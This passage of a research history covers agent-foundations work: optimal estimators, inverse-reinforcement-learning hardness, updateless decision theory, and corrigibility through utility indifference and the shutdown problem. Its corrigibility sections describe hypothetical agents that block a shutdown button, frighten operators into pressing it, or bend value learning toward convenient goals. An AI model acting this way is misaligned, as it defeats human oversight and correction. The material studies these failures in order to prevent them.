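The standards of success are related, though they look different. Kosoy also used a variant of her definition, in which the average of (P(x) − f(x)) × S(x) must be close to zero for every fast, bounded function S, even one that can see P(x). If S(x) is the number of shares that a bettor sells at price P(x), this average is the bettor's average profit. An estimator is therefore optimal in this sense if no fast bettor can make an appreciable average profit from it. The variant implies the original definition, and with a little advice the original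 also implies the variant, though with more slack. In logical induction, by contrast, the market fails only if a trader makes unlimited profits over the whole history.

Estimates also behave like probabilities. Under some assumptions about advice, they are calibrated, so where an estimator gives answers between 70 and 80 per cent, the true frequency approaches that range, provided such answers are not too rare. Estimates for mutually exclusive properties can be added to estimate the probability that any one of them holds. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ little on average.

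The approaches differ more over self-reference. A logical inductor's prices for claims about its own prices come from the same fixed-point search as all its other prices. Kosoy's basic definition fixes the correct answers before an estimator is chosen, so it doesn't cover questions about the estimator's own output, and she had to treat reflection separately. Her theory handles false premises better. If it is hard enough to detect that an input lacks some property, the probability of a further claim conditional on that property is well defined up to a small average error, even for inputs that lack it. Nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for logical inductors.

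### "IRL is hard"

Kosoy next used cryptography to study how machines might learn human goals. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine observes someone's behaviour and infers what that person is trying to achieve. In *IRL is hard*, posted on 13 September 2016, she assumed that public-key encryption is possible and built a game in which a Student must learn a single bit of a Teacher's goals, the target. Everything in the game runs in polynomial time, yet no polynomial-time Student learns anything useful by watching. Each round goes as follows:

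1. A Gamemaster, who knows the target, publishes two encryption keys and keeps the matching decryption keys.
2. The Teacher invents two random strings of bits, encrypts one with each key and posts the results.
3. The Gamemaster decrypts both strings, secretly tosses a coin, and announces a selection of positions in each string. On heads, one string has an odd number of 1s in its selected positions and the other an even number. On tails, the two strings have the same parity, and it is the wrong one for the Teacher.
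4. The Teacher reveals one of the strings, earning one point if it matches the encrypted message and a second if it has the parity that the target calls for.

On heads the Teacher reveals the string with the right parity, and on tails it picks at random, so it averages 1.5 points. The Student is equally likely to see the right or the wrong parity, whatever the target is. To learn more, the Student would have to know whether the other string has the same parity, which the encryption hides.

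The game also has an Adversary, who loses whatever the Teacher gains. The Adversary tries to guess a pattern in the Teacher's encrypted messages and which of the two strings the Teacher will reveal. The Teacher loses a point whenever the Adversary guesses the pattern correctly, and another if it guesses the string correctly and that string has the wrong parity. The Teacher therefore has to act randomly wherever the other rewards leave it a choice. Without the Adversary, it could use those choices to signal the target.

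One commenter objected that the Teacher could still give up one round's reward to state the target openly. Kosoy had conceded in the post that a sufficiently patient Teacher would do this. The reply was that people cannot state their preferences formally, so a machine would have to infer them from behaviour. Another commenter thought hostile environments were a poor model for learning complicated human preferences, and noted that people often solve theoretically hard problems well enough in practice. Kosoy replied that in safety work the burden of proof lies on whoever claims that the bad case is exceptional. She expected a typical environment to reveal only some of a person's goals, but she had no proof of this.

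The construction rules out a guarantee for every polynomial-time environment. It does not show how common environments like the constructed one are, and human teachers do not normally encrypt their choices. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai later gave the first results on efficient IRL in some standard settings. These are compatible with Kosoy's result because they cover a narrower class of problems.

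Kosoy proposed getting around the obstacle by letting the Student secretly decide who is in control. The Student could sometimes act as a Teacher with one target, sometimes act as a Teacher with the other, and sometimes hand control to the real Teacher. An environment that couldn't distinguish these cases couldn't adjust to them, so the Student could learn the target by comparing the outcomes. She thought this would probably give good guarantees in arbitrary environments, but left the details to later work.

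### Agents that cannot contain one another

Kosoy's post of 20 October 2016, *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage agents*, addresses a difficulty agents have in predicting one another. A Bayesian agent can learn to predict others if its initial beliefs give some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what they actually do. But an agent that considers every environment a program can simulate within some time limit needs longer than that limit to weigh them all, so its hypotheses do not include an equally powerful agent. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, only small classes of behaviour were known to meet the grain of truth condition until Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large one using reflective oracles.

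Kosoy regarded their result as significant progress but doubted that it would lead to a full solution. Many oracles are possible, but all the agents must share the same one, and choosing it amounts to deciding in advance which equilibrium they will reach. It was also unclear how the oracles would help an agent deal with anything complex other than similar agents. The oracles are also uncomputable, which she considered the least serious of the three problems.

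She proposed letting hypotheses be incomplete. For example, a hypothesis might specify that the second of two bits is the opposite of the first, but not the probability of either bit's value. Such a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, one that includes every weighted average of its members. With such hypotheses, an agent could learn facts about another agent without simulating it in full.

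Without a single distribution, expected utility doesn't determine a choice, so Kosoy used minimax regret, a rule from the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is the gap between an agent's expected payoff and the best it could have achieved had it known the true distribution. Suppose an agent can take $1 or open a box that holds either $10 or nothing, with no probabilities given. Taking the dollar risks a regret of $9, and opening the box risks a regret of $1. The agent minimizes its worst-case expected regret by opening the box with probability 90 per cent, which keeps that regret at 90 cents in either case. A rule based only on the worst payoff would always take the dollar. Kosoy rejected that rule because it gives no guidance when an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. No strategy can guarantee more than the minimum, however well a machine has paid so far.

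An agent that reapplies minimax regret after each observation may abandon its original plan, so Kosoy required the agent to fix its whole policy in advance. The post is a research proposal and proves no theorem. She hoped to show that if the true environment fits one of the agent's incomplete hypotheses, the agent eventually does about as well as that hypothesis allows. After that, she hoped to derive results about games and find versions that run with limited resources.

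Kosoy later developed infra-Bayesianism with others. This theory still uses incomplete hypotheses and also represents beliefs by convex sets, but its basic decision rule is to maximise the worst expected payoff over the set, the approach she had rejected in 2016. Her later work includes an infra-Bayesian account of how an agent reasons about the physical world it is part of (2021), a paper on the slot-machine problem (2024) and one on decision-making and estimation (2025). None of her post titles from late 2021 to mid-2025 mention optimal estimators, though she returned to a closely related subject in a 2023 post on hypotheses about computations.

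## Decision theory and corrigibility on the forum

Forum members had been working since 2015 on how an agent should compare its options when its choice is a computation it has not finished. After the logical induction paper came out, Garrabrant also turned to decision theory.

### A predictor that the agent can simulate

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the closed box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to one-box. The agent's choice can't change the contents, so taking both boxes always gains $1,000 more. Yet agents that one-box leave with $1,000,000, while those that two-box leave with $1,000. The forum's writers wanted an agent that one-boxes.

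In a harder variant, "agent simulates predictor", the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. If the agent starts by simulating the predictor to find out what is in the closed box, it then does better by taking both boxes, whatever it finds. The predictor can't simulate the agent in full, but it can foresee that an agent built this way will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a less powerful agent might have got the million.

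A 2015 forum post gave a formal version in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that some action earns $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. It uses the axioms of Peano arithmetic and has no time limit. The predictor has limited time but uses the stronger axioms of set theory. If the closed box is full, the agent can confirm this by running the predictor and then prove that two-boxing earns $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the agent can prove that two-boxing earns $1,000 and finds no proof of a higher payoff. It two-boxes either way, and the predictor has a short proof of this.

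The result reverses if the programs swap axioms and time limits. The agent can then prove that the predictor is reliable but has no time to trace the predictor's computation. It finds a proof that one-boxing earns $1,000,000 and no proof of anything better, so it one-boxes and gets the million.

In spring 2016 Alex Mennen proposed letting the agent stop deliberating before it knows too much. The agent estimates each action's expected payoff under logical uncertainty. At an early stage it can't yet simulate the predictor, but one-boxing looks better, so it commits to it. The predictor can simulate the agent up to this point and prove that nothing the agent computes later will change its answer, so it fills the box. The agent can then finish simulating the predictor without losing anything.

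One commenter tried to change the problem so that the agent couldn't stop early. In one version, the agent earns nothing unless it prints a full simulation of the predictor before answering. Mennen replied that the agent could choose its answer first and leave the simulation to a simple subroutine, though the algorithm would need changes to allow this. In another version, the simulation is the key to an encrypted description of the rules, so the agent can't know what it is deciding until it has simulated the predictor. Mennen suggested that the agent could decline to use what it had learned from the simulation. The commenter asked what principle would justify that, and Mennen had no good answer.

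Another commenter doubted that the algorithm would always one-box against a predictor with stronger axioms. The agent might treat its own two-boxing as evidence that those axioms were inconsistent, which would make the prediction unreliable and two-boxing attractive. Mennen had no proof that this could not happen and came to think the problem was more serious than he had first thought. The algorithm seemed to behave sensibly only if the agent did not trust itself too much, and such limited self-trust would be disastrous for an agent that has to plan a series of decisions. He wanted to replace conditional expectations with something closer to "what would happen if", but did not know how to define it.

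### Not updating on a computation

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, offers a more general reason to one-box. An agent that follows UDT uses its initial beliefs to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an act to everything it might observe. It then follows that policy instead of working out which act is best given what it has learned.

A problem called counterfactual mugging shows the difference. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying just loses you $100. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an agent that follows UDT pays.

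Now suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with odd digits counting as tails. An agent can treat a coin toss as an observation and choose its policy without looking, but this is harder with the digit because the agent might compute it while working out which policy is best. An agent that simulates a predictor faces the same difficulty. To get the million, the agent has to choose its policy as if it did not know the result of a computation it can run. Garrabrant called this ability logical updatelessness.

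He hoped that universal inductors, which he introduced on the forum on 14 September 2016, would help. Each is a full probability distribution over bit strings at every stage, not only in the limit, so conditional probabilities are always defined. A universal inductor starts with no axioms, but matching bits to sentences and conditioning on the theorems of arithmetic proved so far gives a logical inductor for arithmetic. The same universal inductor can be used for set theory by conditioning on different theorems. An agent could perhaps choose its policy using the distribution before conditioning, and look at the theorems only afterwards.

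Garrabrant described an agent of this kind that autumn in *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*. One part of the agent produces a list of logical facts. The other part goes through every rule for turning such a list into an action, computes the expected payoff given that it chooses that rule, and picks the one with the highest expected payoff. The agent then applies the chosen rule to the list.

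The attempt failed because a universal inductor is uncertain about which axioms hold, while the agent needed to be uncertain about what computations output. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it usually takes a longer program to describe, so a powerful universal inductor assigns it a low probability. The inductor can therefore predict late digits well from early ones, even without being given any axioms. When the agent tries to consider the case in which the digit was even, its beliefs already nearly rule it out. Garrabrant concluded that uncertainty about axioms was mostly a distraction. A commenter replied that it had been a useful analogy for uncertainty about long computations, but that it was time to move on.

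Garrabrant's next post suggested limiting how much the agent can compute before it chooses. An agent with few resources picks a program to run once it has more, and the later agent runs that program regardless of what it has learned since. But an agent that rewrites itself does the same thing. A causal decision theorist who expects to face Newcomb's predictor next week would, if she could, turn herself into someone who one-boxes. Forum writers called the result "son of" the original theory, and had found the idea unsatisfying because it is hard to say what such a successor would do. Garrabrant argued that logical updatelessness and "son of" were the same idea, at least for agents that gain computing power over time.

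Dai commented that he had proposed something similar on a mailing list in 2011, and that nobody knew how long the first agent should think. If it stops too soon, its estimates are poor and it may choose a terrible policy. If it goes on too long, it learns facts it would have done better to ignore, and loses out in bargaining with other agents. Developers might even race to give their systems less time to think, so that each could commit before the others. The reply was to leave the thinking time as a parameter and try to prove that the agent does well whenever the parameter is high enough and the problems are far enough in the future. Such a proof would show what a solution could achieve without providing one.

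### Learning from earlier agents

Benson-Tilsen had tried to get counterfactuals from experience in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, posted on 27 October 2016. His scheme has a sequence of similar agents, each choosing one action. He changed the traders of logical induction so that each takes a possible action as input and bets on what the world would be like if the agent took it. To choose, an agent computes what the earlier agents did and rewards the traders whose bets about those actions turned out well. It then runs the traders on each of its own options and takes the one with the highest expected payoff.

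He expected the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals. Suppose an agent chooses between $5 and $10 based on proofs. It finds a proof of "if I take the $10, I get nothing", so it takes the $5. The statement is then true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent's design therefore guarantees that the statement is true if the agent finds a proof of it in time. By Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, this guarantee can be enough for such a proof to exist.

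A known defence is for the agent to "play chicken with the universe" by immediately taking any action it proves it will not take. No such proof can then exist, provided the axioms are consistent. In a technical report announced in MIRI's *New report* (2014), Benson-Tilsen had shown that only this defence guarantees the best behaviour for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs.

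In the learning scheme, the trouble comes from bets that nobody ever settles. If the earlier agents all took $5, a trader who predicts disaster for anyone who takes $10 loses nothing by it. The next agent may rely on that prediction and take $5 too. An agent could test such predictions by occasionally acting at random, but this causes it to fail when it can simulate its predictor. In a version of that problem from 2018, *logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* gives the agent's payoff as

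1,000,000 × p + 1,000 if it two-boxes,

where p is the probability of one-boxing according to an earlier stage of the same logical inductor. If the agent nearly always one-boxes, p is close to 1. On the rare occasions when it two-boxes at random, it earns about $1,001,000, because the earlier stage could not foresee that particular experiment. The agent concludes that two-boxing pays better and switches, p falls towards zero, and it ends up with about $1,000. The post proposed estimating counterfactuals from a still earlier stage, but its author later added a note that the article had major flaws.

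In 2017 forum writers identified two main obstacles to a decision theory based on logical inductors. One was that an agent never observes the results of actions it does not take, and the other was the lack of updatelessness about computations. On the second, Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* listed the open problem of finding a prior over logical facts that is very easy to compute and still performs well once the agent updates it on the results of computations.

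Stopping early, as Mennen had suggested, is also difficult for agents that rely on proofs. Such an agent must stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but not before proving that the predictor makes no mistakes. Limits on what short proofs can establish about other proofs make it very unlikely that any moment meets both conditions. A logical inductor has more flexibility because it can come to trust a predictor from its record, without a proof. Some writers therefore had an early stage of the inductor choose a policy for later stages to follow. According to a later post, *Doubts about Updatelessness*, this achieves only partial updatelessness, and further thought about universal inductors and digits of pi had made full updatelessness seem less attainable.

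Little has changed since. Researchers who later worked on the question with Demski came to doubt that a fully satisfactory form of updatelessness exists. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page was still a stub in 2026, and the newest of the eight posts it lists was about eight years old.

### Utility indifference

MIRI's work on corrigibility, the design of machines that accept correction, began with a shutdown button. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) wanted an agent that pursues its normal goal until someone presses the button, then shuts down. The agent should not try to prevent or cause the press, and any agents it builds should also obey the button.

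"Corrigibility" says that penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button seem unpromising, because an agent that still wants to keep running would look for a way to influence its programmers that the penalty's definition failed to cover. The paper argues instead for a design that never gives the agent a reason to look for one.

In *Utility Indifference*, Armstrong (2010) had proposed compensating the agent with extra utility for what it loses when stopped. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if left alone and 4 if someone presses the button to stop it, and the chance of a press is one half. Its expected utility is 7. If it can block the button by giving up 1 unit of utility, it expects 9, so it blocks the button. With a bonus of 6 for being stopped, the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, and only 9 if it blocks it.

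The bonus has to be exactly right. With a bonus of 9, being stopped is worth 13 to the agent, and it expects 11.5 if it does nothing. It could give up 1 to make sure that someone presses the button, and would then expect 12. Soares and colleagues pointed out that such an agent might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to stop it.

The bonus also has to change with the agent's prospects. If a setback reduces what the agent expects when left alone from 10 to 7, being stopped with the old bonus is still worth 10, so the agent now wants to be stopped. One natural way to adjust the bonus is to raise the value of being stopped to whatever the agent can expect given that nobody presses the button, but this gives the agent a reason to manipulate people. Suppose its project is equally likely to go well, for a payoff of 15, or badly, for a payoff of 5. The agent could frighten its operators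 into pressing the button whenever the project goes badly. The button would then go unpressed only when the payoff is 15, so the bonus would raise the value of being stopped to 15 as well. The agent would therefore expect 15, instead of the 10 it would expect without manipulating anyone.

One correction is to ask what would happen if something outside the agent's control set the button's position. Taylor's 2016 forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* examines this version. In it, the roll of a hidden three-sided die almost always leaves the button alone. Very rarely, the roll jams the button so that nobody can press it, and equally rarely, it presses the button without anyone touching it. The agent cares only about the two rare cases. Its actions can't affect the button in either, so it has no reason to press the button or protect it.

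But the agent then acts as if it had strange beliefs. With equal weight on the two rare cases, it treats the button as equally likely to go down whether or not someone is pushing it. It would take a bet at 2 to 1 that the button will stay up while someone pushes, and would nearly always lose. The other problem, which Taylor credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, is more dangerous. If the button jams, people who wanted to stop the agent may try something else, such as bombing it. Because the agent cares about the case in which the button jams, it has a reason to manipulate people in advance so that they won't resist. One could tell people never to use other means, but Taylor thought this brittle and unrealistic, and was unsure whether any form of indifference avoided both problems.

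### Learning what an instruction means

Armstrong spent much of 2016 studying a related motive. A machine that learns its goals from people might influence what it learns so that its goals become easier to achieve. In a post of 14 September, he contrasted learning facts with learning values, with the example of a chocolate bar. A machine that only wants to understand people benefits from knowing accurately what they mean by "chocolate bar". If its goal is to make chocolate bars and it has to complete the definition itself, it benefits from a definition that covers whatever is easiest to make. It may know what people mean by the words, but its goal doesn't require it to use that meaning. Making a machine intelligent enough to understand English would therefore not be enough to make it follow English instructions as intended.

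On 27 October he suggested a remedy based on a counterfactual. The machine should follow an instruction such as "increase human happiness" as a separate learning process, with no interest in the outcome, would interpret it. The machine then gains nothing by adopting a convenient definition, because its own interpretation doesn't count.

Armstrong acknowledged that this leaves a lot to the learning process, which must not change how people use the words or assume that the simplest interpretation is always right. People also have no settled idea of what "happiness" means in situations far outside their experience, so the process would have to extend the concept as well as learn it. A machine with no motive to distort what it learns may still be unable to learn it. Kosoy's encryption game, posted the month before, had shown that an honest observer may learn nothing from watching.

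### The shutdown problem in 2025

Soares and Yudkowsky still presented the shutdown problem as unsolved in 2025, in material accompanying their book on the dangers of superhuman AI. Part of the difficulty lies in the preferences the agent would need. It should not give up anything to switch from running to being stopped, or the reverse. Suppose this holds both when running is worth 10 and when it is worth 11. An agent that assigns a single number to every outcome would then have to value being stopped at both 10 and 11. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* concludes that the agent's preferences must have a gap, so that it neither prefers one of the two outcomes nor values them equally. More recent theorems show a similar problem for agents without such gaps. If such an agent values a short life and a long one equally, the slightest improvement to either makes it seek or resist shutdown.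 Some researchers are therefore trying to build agents with incomplete preferences.

A reader of the 2025 material objected that a form of utility indifference already solves the narrower problem of switching an agent from one goal to another. In his example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 to make up for the delay. The calculation uses his position when she presses the button, so he can't profit by arranging for her to press it after a setback.

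Bob has no reason to interfere with the button, but he also has no reason to prepare for it being pressed. He would not spend even one extra minute to take a route that passes close to both places, or to repair his radio receiver if it broke. Soares and colleagues had wanted a system that repairs its safety measures or at least reports the fault.
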